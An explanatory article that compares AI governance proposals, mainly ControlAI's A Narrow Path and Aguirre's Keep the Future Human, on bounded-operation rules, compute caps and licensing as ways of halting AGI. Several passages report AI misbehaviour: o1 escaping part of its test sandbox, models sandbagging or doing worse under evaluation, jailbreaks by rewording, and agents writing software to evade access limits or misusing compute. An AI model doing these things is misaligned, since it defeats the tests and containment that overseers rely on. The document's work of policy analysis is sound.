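# Tool-only AI proposals that use bounded-operation rules to halt AGI

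## What a bounded-operation rule is and how it can stop general AI

A bounded-operation rule requires the developer of an AI system to state limits on what the system can do and use, and to show that those limits hold, before building or releasing it. Between 2023 and 2026, several campaigners and researchers proposed such rules under various names. Their main concern was artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across most cognitive work and can act on its own. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and is far more capable than people across most of that work.

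A program that looks for tumours in medical scans could probably satisfy a bounded-operation rule. A general system that acts on its own probably could not at present, because nobody knows how to demonstrate its limits. If no system of a given kind can satisfy a rule, the rule is a de facto ban on that kind of system, even if it forbids nothing by name, and some people who propose these rules want that result. The same form of rule can allow one program and stop another because of how developers make the two.

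### Narrow models, general models and agents

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) distinguishes narrow AI from general-purpose AI by training. Developers train a narrow system for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or recognising images, and have to retrain it for anything else. A general-purpose system, such as ChatGPT, can perform a wide range of tasks, including many that nobody explicitly trained it to do.

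Experts classify some systems differently. Aguirre counts AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as narrow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by over 100 independent experts, lists AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to other jobs, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing new peptides. A law based on the word "general" would therefore treat AlphaFold 3 differently depending on whose definition the drafters chose. A law based on a demonstrated limit on what the program can do would avoid that problem, since all these jobs concern molecules.

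An agent is a system that takes actions itself instead of leaving them to the user. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) contrasts a process, which executes a program, with an agent, which pursues a goal and revises its course of action within limits of information, resources, authority and time. Developers usually build an agent by adding software called "scaffolding" to a general-purpose model. Scaffolding gives the model memory, a web browser and control of a computer, and lets it plan over many steps. The same model can therefore be part of a harmless system or a risky one. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, an early-2025 post from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz argues that what counts is the abilities of the whole system, which scaffolding can expand and monitoring can reduce.

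These debates also distinguish the computation used for training, which produces a model, from the computation used for inference, which is running the finished model. Researchers count both in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Aguirre estimates that training models like the GPT series, Claude and Gemini takes about 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Every person on Earth doing one calculation every five seconds would need around a billion years to match that. The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10^26, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of the expert review. For inference, Aguirre's rough estimate is that 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second is enough for a model to handle text at human speed. Newer "reasoning" models use far more than that because they work through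 long intermediate steps before answering, so the training figure alone has become a poorer guide to what a system can do.

### Task bounds and resource bounds

A task bound is a demonstrated limit on the kinds of task a system can perform. A resource bound is a demonstrated limit on what a system may use, such as computation, time, money or network access. The combination predates the current campaigns. In EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), a talk by the researcher Eric Drexler, AI systems perform services for people "in bounded time with bounded resources". Drexler was describing AI as he saw it then, and the later proposals would permit only systems that fit his description.

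Both definitions depend on the word "demonstrated", so a developer does not bound an assistant just by intending it to schedule meetings. The campaign group ControlAI and Convergence Analysis both call a system "unbounded AI" if nobody can give justified upper limits on its capabilities, and for Mateusz those limits must be tight enough to exclude a catastrophe. The term is partly about human knowledge, since a system of modest ability is still unbounded if nobody can show that its ability is modest.

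### Why developers cannot read the limits off the design

Engineers work out how much traffic a bridge can carry before anyone builds it. In the Future of Life Institute's 2024 podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti, who founded and directs ControlAI, made this comparison and complained that AI developers do nothing like it. Ordinary software does allow something similar. As Aguirre points out, a chess program may play moves that no grandmaster foresaw, but it will only play chess, because a programmer wrote its instructions and they concern chess.

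A neural network's behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, that nobody picks by hand. To train a network to label pictures, for example, the training software feeds in an image, and the network outputs a probability for each possible label. The software computes a score from the probability of the correct label and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved that score. It then moves on to the next image, repeating this cycle a huge number of times. The final weights score well, but the procedure doesn't produce a list of what else the network can do. Miotti calls such networks "found systems" because developers find them through mathematical optimisation rather than designing them.

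The gap between the training objective and the resulting abilities is especially wide in language models. They are first trained to predict text, but that text contains the products of many different tasks, so a network that predicts it well has to acquire some ability at those tasks. Aguirre notes that GPT-4 ended up with many capabilities its trainers neither predicted nor intended. Developers do have "scaling laws", empirical rules that connect more computation with better scores. When an interviewer raised these, Miotti answered that they do not let developers predict at what point a model will write code at a given human level or begin to persuade people.

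So developers find out by testing afterwards, which makes a task bound hard to show, because the bound sets a maximum on a system's abilities and tests establish only a minimum. A passed test proves that a system can do at least that much, but a failed one may mean either that the system lacks the ability or that the tester asked in the wrong way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples of this problem: researchers got past models' safeguards by putting harmful requests in the past tense, and in some experiments models performed worse under evaluation than they did elsewhere.

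A tumour scanner is also a neural network with equally unreadable weights, but its bounds come from outside the weights. Miotti considers the scanner bounded because its training data contain only cancer images, it can output only text, and its developer has not given it access to anything that can execute code. An inspector can check all of that without understanding the network. A large language model does not meet the training-data condition because it is trained on a large share of the good text ever written. An agent usually fails the code-execution condition as well, because its buyers want it to run programs. Aguirre and Miotti both think that general systems with guaranteed limits are possible in principle, but say that present methods do not produce them.

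### An invented permit application

The following example is invented, and so are its figures. A regulator issues permits for AI systems and asks each applicant for four things:

- a list of the tasks that the system can perform
- a compute budget
- a list of the other systems that it can access
- evidence that it cannot exceed any of the three

One applicant sells an invoice checker. Its network compares a scanned invoice with the matching purchase order and gives one of three outputs: match, mismatch, or refer to a clerk. The other applicant sells a general agent, a large language model with a browser, an email account, a payment card and the ability to write and run code. This applicant advertises the agent as able to help with any office work, including invoices.

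The invoice checker's task list has one entry, which is complete because the program has only three possible outputs. The program may still approve a forged invoice, because a task bound limits the kind of thing that can go wrong but does not make the program accurate. The agent's developer can easily list the uses that customers will pay for, but the regulator asked what the system can do, and "office work" covers writing software, negotiating with suppliers and researching nearly anything. If the developer shortens the list to invoices, it has to show that the agent cannot do the rest. Training the model to refuse other requests would not show this, because users can often get round a refusal by rewording. Mateusz runs into the same difficulty in a sketch of a bounded computer assistant, which needs general computer skills but must lack the skills to get round its safety measures, and these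 are largely the same skills.

The agent does better on the compute budget. The invoice checker does a fixed amount of arithmetic per page, say 10^10 FLOP, so 10,000 pages a day take 10^14 FLOP. The agent's consumption varies with the length of its reasoning, but its developer can install a meter that cuts it off at a ceiling. But the meter covers only the developer's own machines. An agent with a payment card could rent more computation elsewhere or use another company's model for part of the work, so the budget holds only if the agent's access list blocks these routes. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) addresses a similar risk inside AI companies. One of its four safeguards is a set of tools for detecting internal agents that misuse computation, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs.

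The invoice checker's access list has two entries, a folder of scans that it reads and a table of results that it writes to. It has no network connection. The agent's list would have to include the whole internet and everyone who answers its emails. The developer could shorten that list by allowing access to only a dozen approved sites, but the limit would then depend on the software that enforces it, and the agent might write software to get around it. Miotti cites a test that OpenAI ran on its model o1. Testers gave the model a computer security puzzle that happened to be broken, and it gained control of part of the machine hosting the test, started a fresh environment and solved the puzzle there. It did not leave the server, but it did cross one barrier that its testers had set up.

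An inspector can check the invoice checker in an afternoon by looking at its three outputs, its fixed arithmetic and the missing network connection. The agent's developer instead provides test results showing 10,000 trials without a breach of any limit. If the true chance of a breach per use is p, the chance of 10,000 clean trials is (1 − p)^10,000, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 3 in 10,000. A perfect record is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with about 300 breaches a day if customers use the agent a million times a day. Even this assumes that the trials resemble real use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that pre-deployment tests do not reliably predict behaviour in the world.

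The regulator refuses the agent a permit. Its developer can still get one by removing the browser, email account, payment card and code tool and limiting the output to three choices, which turns the agent into an invoice checker. The large model inside would remain as capable as before for anyone who stole its weights and connected them to other tools, so it matters a good deal whether a permit covers the model or only the product around it.

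### Three ways to stop AGI

The regulator in the example stopped the agent without mentioning AGI. A legislature could instead define AGI or superintelligence and forbid anyone to build it. ControlAI's plan *A Narrow Path* has a similar aim, to prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years, but pursues it through more specific conditions. An open prohibition makes the law's purpose clear to everybody, but what it prohibits is hard to define. Aguirre says that "AGI" has never been well defined, and mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined it as AI that generates $100 billion in revenue. And if developers cannot predict what a training run will produce, they cannot always tell beforehand whether it would break the law.

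A compute cap is a legal limit on the computation used to train or run an AI system, usually counted in FLOP. Aguirre wants caps on both. Inspectors can apply a cap before a system exists because computation can be counted, and because the necessary chips sit in large data centres and come from a handful of manufacturers. But computation is only an approximate measure of capability. Better algorithms produce more capability from the same number of operations, and developers can use little computation to train a small model on the outputs of a powerful one, a technique called "distillation". A cap also applies regardless of a system's purpose, so it would ban an enormous protein model above the limit but allow a general agent just below it.

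A bounded-operation rule sets a standard of proof, so it doesn't need a definition of AGI or a numerical threshold. Gaps in scientific understanding make those two approaches awkward, but under a bounded-operation rule the same gaps are grounds for refusal. The rule's effect depends on how strict the standard is. An inspector who accepts clean test results will approve the agent, while one who requires something like the calculations that show a bridge will hold will refuse it, and may also have to refuse the general-purpose systems that almost a billion people already use.

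### Five questions for each proposal

Real proposals mix these approaches, and they leave different things unsaid. Five questions bring out the differences.

1. What does the rule bound? It may cover every task a system can perform or only dangerous ones. Miotti would accept a general system whose developer could show that it will not, for example, help anyone make biological weapons. That is much less than a complete task list.
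2. Who must prove it? In aviation and nuclear power the burden falls on the builder. *A Framework for Ensuring Robust and Reliable AI Systems* has the same arrangement for AI above some threshold of risk or capability. If the regulator had to prove danger instead, the current ignorance about neural networks would favour the developer.
3. What counts as proof? The demand in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) is that developers be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The *Framework* is stricter, and its position is that experimental tests alone cannot justify high confidence. Miotti would accept a guarantee that a model's training data contained no chemistry, provided that it had not picked up the subject some other way.
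4. Do the authors state the ban? Some say openly that they want to halt AGI. Others describe a safety standard and leave readers to work out that no general system meets it.
5. What is the exit condition, meaning what would someone have to show or agree before the prohibition lifts? It can be a date, a scientific result or a political decision. A standard of proof seems to come with its own exit, since a developer need only meet it, but that is worth little if nobody has said what meeting it would look like for a general system.

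## ControlAI's A Narrow Path and its condition of no unbounded AIs

ControlAI arrived at its bounds condition after an earlier proposal that relied mainly on a compute cap. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) recommended what governments should agree to at the first international AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It called for an international consortium to take over all work on AGI, a worldwide limit on the computation that anyone else could use for training, and a duty on the larger developers below that limit to prove their systems safe.

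*A Narrow Path* calls the consortium MAGIC, short for Multinational AGI Consortium. Its scientists would work in closed facilities on an isolated network, trying to learn how to control very capable systems. The consortium would also maintain a "kill switch", meaning the contacts and procedures that governments need to stop a training run or withdraw a model quickly. Regulators would rehearse using it, for example by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

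Nobody outside MAGIC could train a system with more than 10^24 FLOP. Below a lower "danger threshold", for which Miotti and Wasil gave no figure, developers could continue as before. Between the two limits, a developer would have to convince a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Aguirre estimates that training models like the GPT series, Claude and Gemini took 10 to 100 times the upper limit, so the cap would have stopped companies from training more models like those they were already selling.

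The companies were offering "responsible scaling policies", voluntary promises to test models for dangerous capabilities as they grow. Miotti and Wasil objected that these policies presume a model is safe until an auditor shows otherwise. They also pointed out that the tests need a complete list of dangerous capabilities, which nobody has.

They wanted affirmative evidence instead. A developer might show that it knows every fact the model knows, that it can stop the model from ever producing certain content, or that getting round the model's safeguards would cost an attacker more than, say, $100,000. They offered these only as examples and conceded that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". On paper, the band between the two thresholds is a licensing system, but at first nobody could have obtained a licence.

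Miotti and Wasil called this ignorance concerning and expected developers to invent new methods. They suggested borrowing from nuclear regulation, where the American regulator caps the added cancer risk for people living near a reactor at 0.1%, and the builder has to show that the plant stays under that limit. Engineers can attempt that calculation because pumps and valves have known failure rates, but nobody has such figures for language model failures.

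They hoped governments would have a draft treaty six months after the summit and that most major AI powers would sign it within twelve. That did not happen. In October 2024, ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a much longer plan that depends less on a single number.

### Three phases and a 20-year target

*A Narrow Path* has three phases. Phase 0, "Safety", consists of national laws and institutions that would keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, "Stability", is an international system that would stop those laws from collapsing once countries start to compete. It would have inspectors, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a joint laboratory called GUARD, which would do riskier research than private companies would be allowed to do and share whatever it had proved safe. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", scientists would learn to measure and predict intelligence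 well enough for engineers to build "transformative" AI, which could automate a great deal of human labour but would still be a tool under human control.

In the Future of Life Institute interview, the host, Gus Docker, asked Miotti why he had chosen 20 years and not five or 50. Miotti called the number a "forcing function". With a set figure, planners must ask whether the measures together would hold superintelligence off for that long, whereas they otherwise tend to settle for measures that help a little. He also expects governments to be slow and projects to overrun. If nobody intervenes, he thinks superintelligence could arrive within three to 15 years of 2024. Docker suggested that the halt should last until researchers can understand and align such systems, with 20 years as a figure for people to rally around, and Miotti agreed. He thinks that work might take less than 20 years if governments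 hurry.

Phase 0 rests on four safety conditions:

- no AIs that improve other AIs
- no AIs that can break out of their environment, meaning the computers and networks that are supposed to contain them
- no unbounded AIs
- a limit on general intelligence, so that no system becomes superhuman across general tasks

ControlAI attached six policies to these conditions, including a licensing system for large models and an international treaty. The policy for unbounded AIs would allow a company to deploy a system only with a valid safety justification. Independent national regulators would judge the justifications, and could stop a training run, revoke a licence permanently, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

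The limit on general intelligence is an open prohibition, which regulators would enforce mainly by measuring computation. Because better algorithms make that measure less reliable, the licensing system adds a second test, which compares an AI with people who work remotely for pay on the same tasks. If the AI does better, regulators would treat it as though it had crossed the compute threshold.

Miotti says the other conditions depend on the bounds condition. If nobody knows everything a system can do, nobody can certify that it cannot escape or improve its successors.

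### The evidence Miotti would accept

Miotti compares AI with nuclear power plants as well as bridges. A regulator wants to know before construction that heavy rain won't make the plant explode, and the builder can show this because physicists understand how the plant works. With AI, people may still be discovering what a model can do a year after its release.

Docker objected that engineers have often built things first and found the theory afterwards, as they did with the steam engine. Miotti answered that other people survive a factory explosion or a plane crash and learn from it, while a failure with superintelligence might leave nobody to learn. This is a good reason to demand bounds in advance from any system that could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but a much weaker one for an ordinary chatbot. Someone therefore has to judge roughly how dangerous a system might be before asking its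 developer for proof.

His two examples of systems that pass are the cancer-scanning network, whose data, outputs and connections an inspector can check from outside, and AlphaFold. He says a developer could be very confident, though not necessarily 100% certain, that AlphaFold will produce only protein structures, especially if nobody connects it to other tools. So the standard of proof is high confidence based on how the system is built, which is weaker than mathematical proof.

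A general system has no single domain, so it cannot pass in the same way. Miotti asks for less in this case. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said the developer should show limits on "any capability of concern", including anything illegal where the system operates, such as helping to make biological weapons or revealing classified information about nuclear weapons.

Miotti's two standards can conflict on the same system. He says elsewhere in the interview that a more powerful AlphaFold, covering most of chemistry and biology, could help someone create a new pathogen. Such a program would be bounded in the same sense as AlphaFold, since it does nothing outside its field, but it would have the kind of capability that Miotti wants general systems to lack. His solution is to control who can use it, for instance by letting GUARD release it only to member governments. The list of capabilities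 of concern also has a problem that he and Wasil raised in 2023, when they criticised company policies because nobody has a complete list of dangerous capabilities, so a developer's proof under the bounds condition would cover only the capabilities regulators had thought to include.

Miotti leaves the method of proof to developers and gives a few examples. One is a guarantee that a model has learned no chemistry, which would require its developer to search training data containing a large share of everything ever written. Showing what the model has or has not worked out for itself is harder, since the developer would have to understand the network's internals or rely on tests. Another example is interpretability, the study of how a network represents information internally, which would have to advance far enough to show that a particular ability is absent.

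He is also hopeful about formal verification, in which programmers prove mathematically that software meets a written specification. He mentions its use in military helicopters and nuclear engineering, and research at ARIA, a British government agency, on a language for specifying what an AI system should do. He doesn't expect anyone to prove everything about a general system. A developer might instead fix the amount of computation, cut off the internet and prove that under those assumptions the system cannot do anything extreme. This resource bound would hold only while the system stayed inside its container. It would also prevent the system from using a browser or an email account, which make an agent worth buying.

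### Whether the condition is a hidden ban

Miotti thinks developers could in principle bound general systems, but he told the Future of Life Institute that he doubts anyone could predict the limits of a full superintelligence. If he is right that nobody has yet built a bounded general system, a country that strictly enforced the condition today could not lawfully deploy any general system. The condition would be a de facto ban on these systems until somebody invented a convincing way to prove that they are bounded.

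ControlAI announces its aim of banning superintelligence at the start of the plan and includes a separate limit on general intelligence, so the condition is not a covert ban on superintelligence. The charge of a covert ban has more force for ordinary general-purpose models. Miotti says that the 20-year halt "doesn't mean stopping other AI development". He also expects that, at current rates, machines would automate most labour without superintelligence and workplaces would be completely different within five to 10 years. It is hard to see how this could happen if the only lawful systems resembled AlphaFold and the cancer scanner, because most of the automation people now expect comes from general models, which nobody has bounded.

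Regulators could reconcile the two positions by accepting imperfect evidence from today's models and becoming stricter as capabilities rise. Miotti may intend something like this, since he says that chatbots alone would not worry him as much as autonomous agents. The condition would then be weaker than its name suggests, and regulators would decide when it began to operate as a ban. If they instead applied it strictly from the start, chatbots might have to be banned too, and ControlAI ought to tell the public so.

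### Found systems and the ban on AIs improving AIs

The condition that no AI may improve another AI protects the bounds condition. If a developer proved limits for a system, and the system then improved itself or built a stronger successor, the proof would no longer describe the system in use. Miotti considers any other safeguard useless without this one, because AIs that improve at machine speed would outpace their human supervisors.

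Programmers constantly use programs to optimise other programs, so ControlAI based the condition on Miotti's category of found systems to avoid covering all software. Miotti said in the Future of Life Institute interview that the condition applies when one found system improves another. The clearest violation would be GPT-4 helping considerably to develop GPT-5. A human programmer may still improve an AI, and handwritten code may optimise other handwritten code. A company may use AI to transcribe a meeting about AI development, and chip designers may use it to design chips, even though better chips also speed up AI.

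ControlAI defended the condition by saying that the definition affects only a very small part of AI activity. A reader replied that it seemed to cover nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT. The reader was right about the definition. ChatGPT is a found system, and so is the cancer scanner, even though the scanner is bounded. But a found system is not automatically illegal. A person who uses ChatGPT to write a letter isn't improving another AI, so the condition does not apply. The condition would affect AI companies, whose programmers would lose much of the help they get from their own products.

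It is unclear how much AI help programmers would lose. *A Narrow Path* forbids AIs to play a "major role" in improving other AIs, but exempts trivial functions and the correction of typing errors. One critic of the condition gave the example of a short program that tries different training settings and records which work best. Some programmers would call that trivial, although it directly improves a model. Programmers also often edit functions that an assistant has drafted. They could have written these functions themselves, so the AI only made the work faster, but Miotti is worried about speed. The critic concluded that any line would be either too strict for companies to accept or too loose to matter, and that companies would push hard against it either way.

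The critic also doubted that the condition adds much, because a plan that already prevents escape, demands bounds and limits general intelligence covers most ways self-improvement could end badly. The remaining risks are a sudden, accidental jump in capability, whose likelihood experts dispute, and malicious developers, whom a government could probably stop better by other means. The critic would prefer a less burdensome plan built around "control evaluations", which test whether safeguards would hold even if the model tried to defeat them.

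Miotti conceded in October 2024 that self-improvement is a matter of degree and that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already used their models to speed up their engineers. He wants the law to forbid full self-improvement, require companies to adopt protocols against it and leave borderline cases to the courts. His argument about bounds seems to justify forbidding a deployed system to alter itself, and a regulator could quite easily write that rule into a permit. The argument supports restrictions on coding assistants less strongly, because a regulator can always require new proof for a new model, however its developers wrote the code.

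### The red-teaming of June 2025

In June 2025, Apart Research ran a short AI safety research competition to red-team *A Narrow Path*, that is, to attack the plan in order to find its weak points. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* reproduces the summary of an entry by Gideon Daniel Giftson, who reviewed all six policies. He concluded that the policies on AI capabilities "lack technical soundness", that states have too little incentive to sign the treaty, and that the licensing framework is inequitable. He wanted oversight to begin with chip manufacturing. A reviewer praised the entry for raising sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test or its developer makes it do so. Sandbagging would undermine the comparison with remote workers, since a system that hides its ability would appear to be under the limit.

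Giftson also called for a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up. A strict bounds condition would have nearly the same effect in practice, and lifting either would depend on the same scientific progress, but the moratorium states the prohibition openly. One person's competition entry is modest evidence about the plan's flaws, and Giftson himself wrote that his changes would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. Still, it is significant that he set out to repair the plan and ended up asking for an explicit ban.

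Another participant tested Phase 0 against Chinese politics, starting with the independent regulator. Chinese agencies work under the Communist Party, and ministries, local governments and favoured companies can put pressure on them. Local officials gain from growth and prestige, so they may protect a successful AI company in their region. Something similar happened with air pollution between 2013 and 2017, when local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. The situation improved only after Beijing sent its own inspection teams.

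These weaknesses would undermine a bounds condition more than a compute cap. A foreign inspector can count the chips in a data centre and check the total against the host government's report. To assess a safety justification, the inspector would have to judge a long technical argument, and would struggle to tell whether a regulator had accepted a weak one because of pressure, incompetence or honest disagreement.

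The participant expected China's incentives to change too. China has reason to stay in a treaty while its companies need foreign chips, but less reason as it learns to make its own. The critique suggested copying China's civil nuclear sector, where IAEA inspectors work alongside national bodies that are competent, though not independent of the Party. It also recommended settling early what members would gain from staying in, which ControlAI leaves mostly to Phase 1. Such a treaty could still include a bounds condition, provided foreign experts could read the safety justifications themselves.

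### Whether enforcement needs authoritarian powers

Docker also raised the more basic objection that an international system able to stop everyone on Earth from developing superintelligence would need a degree of control that many people consider authoritarian, and that some of them would rather take their chances with the technology. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti replied that nobody is allowed to build nuclear or biological weapons at home, and that people are glad of this and do not consider it totalitarian. He accepted that there are trade-offs, such as between speed and safety, and said that mature societies have to make them.

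The reply shows that a free country can forbid a technology, but it doesn't show how closely the country must watch its citizens to enforce the ban, and software is harder to watch than uranium. Miotti's argument about timing is better. While the necessary chips are in a few large data centres, inspectors can leave private homes alone. If dangerous systems spread to millions of people before controls are in place, only mass surveillance could contain them. On this view, people who care about privacy should want controls early.

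That argument works well for limits on computation. ControlAI would restrict the total computing power of each data centre as well as the size of each training run, so that anyone breaking the rules would need a long time, or a lot of smuggled chips, to train a forbidden model. Arms-control experts call the equivalent delay for nuclear weapons "breakout time". The argument is weaker for the conditions on self-improvement and unbounded systems, because an inspector who counts chips will not discover that a programmer used a language model to rewrite a training script. Miotti relies there on company protocols, staff training, liability and the courts, which are less intrusive than surveillance but easier to evade. The rules would also have to work for 20 years, while better algorithms steadily reduce the computation a dangerous system needs and make it less effective to watch only the largest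 sites.

Miotti believes that the alternative to international cooperation is war, since a state that feared superintelligence would eventually have to force its rivals to stop, and several of those rivals have nuclear weapons. His precedents for cooperation are the IAEA, the international rejection of human cloning and the Biological Weapons Convention. He admits that states have sometimes broken the convention. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after signing it, and the convention has no inspectorate that could have detected the programme. The IAEA is the better model because it carries out inspections, and Miotti proposes similar ones.

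### The condition in ControlAI's 2025 briefs

ControlAI kept the bounds condition, with important changes of wording, in the shorter documents it wrote for politicians in 2025. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* is a brief for lawmakers in any country. Its British version, which has the same title, proposes turning the government's AI Security Institute into the regulator. *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), sent to the White House on 14 March, recommends an equivalent agency for the United States.

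All three propose the same licences. A developer needs a training licence above 10^25 FLOP, and a data centre needs a compute licence above 10^17 FLOP per second. An unlicensed data centre running constantly at that speed would take 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach the training threshold, which suggests the breakout time Miotti has in mind. If better algorithms cut the necessary computation to a tenth, the same data centre would need about four months. In 2023 Miotti and Wasil wanted to forbid training above 10^24 FLOP outside MAGIC. By 2025 ControlAI had raised the threshold to 10^25 FLOP and would let developers cross it with a licence.

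ControlAI also proposes an application licence for products that companies build on a licensed model. In the American version, applicants would have to declare the purposes and sectors for which they will use the model, so that a company cannot get a general system approved for one narrow use and then sell it for others. This resembles the task list in a bounded-operation rule, but the company does not have to show that the model can do nothing else.

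The regulator would also enforce four prohibitions, based on the four conditions of *A Narrow Path*, even on models below the licensing thresholds. According to ControlAI, the regulator could revoke an offender's licences, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges. The rule against environmental breakout would let the regulator forbid access to outside networks, even when the developer has authorised it, if the extent of the access is unsafe by design. The regulator could refuse an agent with a browser and a payment card on that ground alone.

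"No Unbounded AIs" now means that nobody may develop or deploy a system without a "safety case", a structured argument that the system is safe enough. The policy in *A Narrow Path* applied to deployment, so the new wording also covers development and could stop a training run. But the condition also became weaker in one respect, because ControlAI's general brief defines safety cases as robust arguments for why the AI "won't use the capabilities of concern", which allows the AI to have those capabilities. In Miotti's chemistry example, the model had to lack knowledge of chemistry. Under the 2025 wording, a model could contain the knowledge needed to make a nerve agent, and its developer could still pass by showing that safeguards and monitoring would keep that knowledge from being used.

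The British and American versions require a robust safety case "regarding" capabilities of concern, which could mean showing either that the model lacks them or that it will not use them. An AI Safety Board would define the thresholds and capabilities for licensing, so its members would largely decide whether the condition stopped most general systems or allowed them with adequate documentation.

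ControlAI also discusses AGI most openly in its American submission. It praises "tool" or "narrow" AI for uses from cancer research to national security, and compares building AGI to building the Doomsday Machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. It defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Yet none of its four prohibitions names AGI. The one on superintelligence bars only AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, so a system that only matched human intelligence would not break it. To stop AGI at that level, the regulator would have to use the rules against breakout or AIs improving AIs or, most probably, the requirement for a safety case.

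## Anthony Aguirre's Keep the Future Human

*Keep the Future Human* explicitly aims to stop AGI, which ControlAI's rules would do only indirectly. In an earlier version, *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2023) argued that nobody should train a neural network to be better than nearly everyone at a wide range of intellectual tasks. By the fourth version, released under the new title in March 2025, he had changed the limit he proposed and added rules for systems below it.

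### What changed between 2023 and 2025

In 2023 Aguirre avoided the term AGI because, he said, general-purpose AI already existed and would probably keep improving without a clear moment at which it became something else. He wrote instead of "superhuman general-purpose AI" and imagined a gate just beyond the best systems of the time, such as GPT-4, with systems that could compete with human experts outside it.

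Aguirre wanted to prevent AGI by limiting computation. He left the figures for the limits blank in his detailed plan, but in a footnote about home graphics cards he used 10^25 FLOP for training and 10^16 FLOP per second for running a model. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a training limit of that size would have stopped the field at roughly its existing level.

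The 2025 caps are 10^27 FLOP for training, 100 times the earlier figure, and 10^20 FLOP per second for operation, 10,000 times the earlier figure. Aguirre notes that no system trained by then had needed as much compute as the training cap allows. He would now prohibit "full AGI" and superintelligence but only manage expert-level general systems, which his 2023 proposal would have prohibited. OpenAI had by then announced o3, which he counts as expert-level, so keeping the old limit would have meant undoing finished work, which he had warned in 2023 is very hard. Developers could pass the new limit too if governments take years to act.

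Aguirre also accepted the term AGI, but he expands it as "autonomous general intelligence". He defines full AGI as a system that can autonomously perform roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level, learn efficiently and transfer knowledge between fields. This is a stricter definition than matching people across most cognitive work. The essay also gained a long part on what should replace AGI, and on its home page Aguirre promises to explain both how to close the gates and "what we should build instead".

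### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre rates systems as strong or weak in three properties:

- A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out tasks of many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight. It also counts as strong if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify, but GPT-4 does not.
- Strong generality means a wide scope, including tasks that nobody specifically trained the system for, and an ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, and so does MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself several games. AlphaFold does not.
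- Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, MuZero and o3 qualify, but GPT-4 and Siri do not.

In early 2025, Aguirre thought that only human beings combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He believes that the most acute risks come from combining all three, and that a system lacking one of them is easier to manage. A self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive. A capable general model that only answers questions needs somebody to act on its answers. A personal assistant may be general and autonomous, but if it is not very intelligent, the harm it can do is limited. He doesn't call any of these systems safe, and compares a tool to a chainsaw, which is dangerous in a different way from a pet tiger.

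The scheme depends on keeping the properties separate, which Aguirre admits in a footnote is difficult because pushing hard on one tends to raise the others. Autonomy is the hardest to separate. He thinks chatbots have remained assistants partly by design, but largely because they were too unreliable to trust with complex actions. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time completes a 20-step task about 54% of the time (0.97^20), while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes it about 98% of the time. A passive model with added scaffolding could therefore become a useful agent just by making fewer mistakes.

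In a table of abilities that models lacked in mid-2024, Aguirre gave a 90% chance that combining existing techniques would produce human-level agency. His suggested remedies are "myopic" models deliberately built to plan poorly, and pure "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Both would compete with agents that do the work themselves, so companies would need a strong reason to sell them, which his liability rules would provide.

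### Counting and capping computation

The first of Aguirre's four measures is compute accounting. Developers would report the computation behind any model above 10^25 FLOP in training or 10^18 FLOP per second in operation. The operating figure corresponds to about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 100 of the newer B200s, which would cost around $5 million. Companies would at first submit good-faith estimates every quarter, and eventually each model output would carry a cryptographically attested total.

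Aguirre's counting method closes a loophole in ordinary compute caps. For any output, the developer must count every computation whose result could have changed that output, including the training of any other model that supplied data, back to the point where a human significantly changed the input. Suppose a company trains a large model with 8 × 10^26 FLOP and distils it into a small one using another 10^24. The small model counts as slightly more than 8 × 10^26 because the large model's training is included. If the large model also writes the training data for a successor that uses a further 8 × 10^26, the successor counts as 1.6 × 10^27 and exceeds the cap.

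The accounting therefore slows AIs that help build other AIs, a practice ControlAI would forbid directly. It would be hard to apply strictly, though. Models train on web pages, many of which now contain text that other models wrote, and nobody has a record of which pages those are or how much computation it took to generate the text.

The second measure is the pair of caps, which Aguirre would enforce through the chips themselves. He says the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. Any cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP per second would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which might be the manufacturer. The governor would license a fixed amount of computation at a time and could switch a model off by withholding the next licence. Chips could also block connections to any chip not on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster.

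Governors could check where a chip is by timing its replies to signed messages. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within a millisecond must be within about 150 kilometres.

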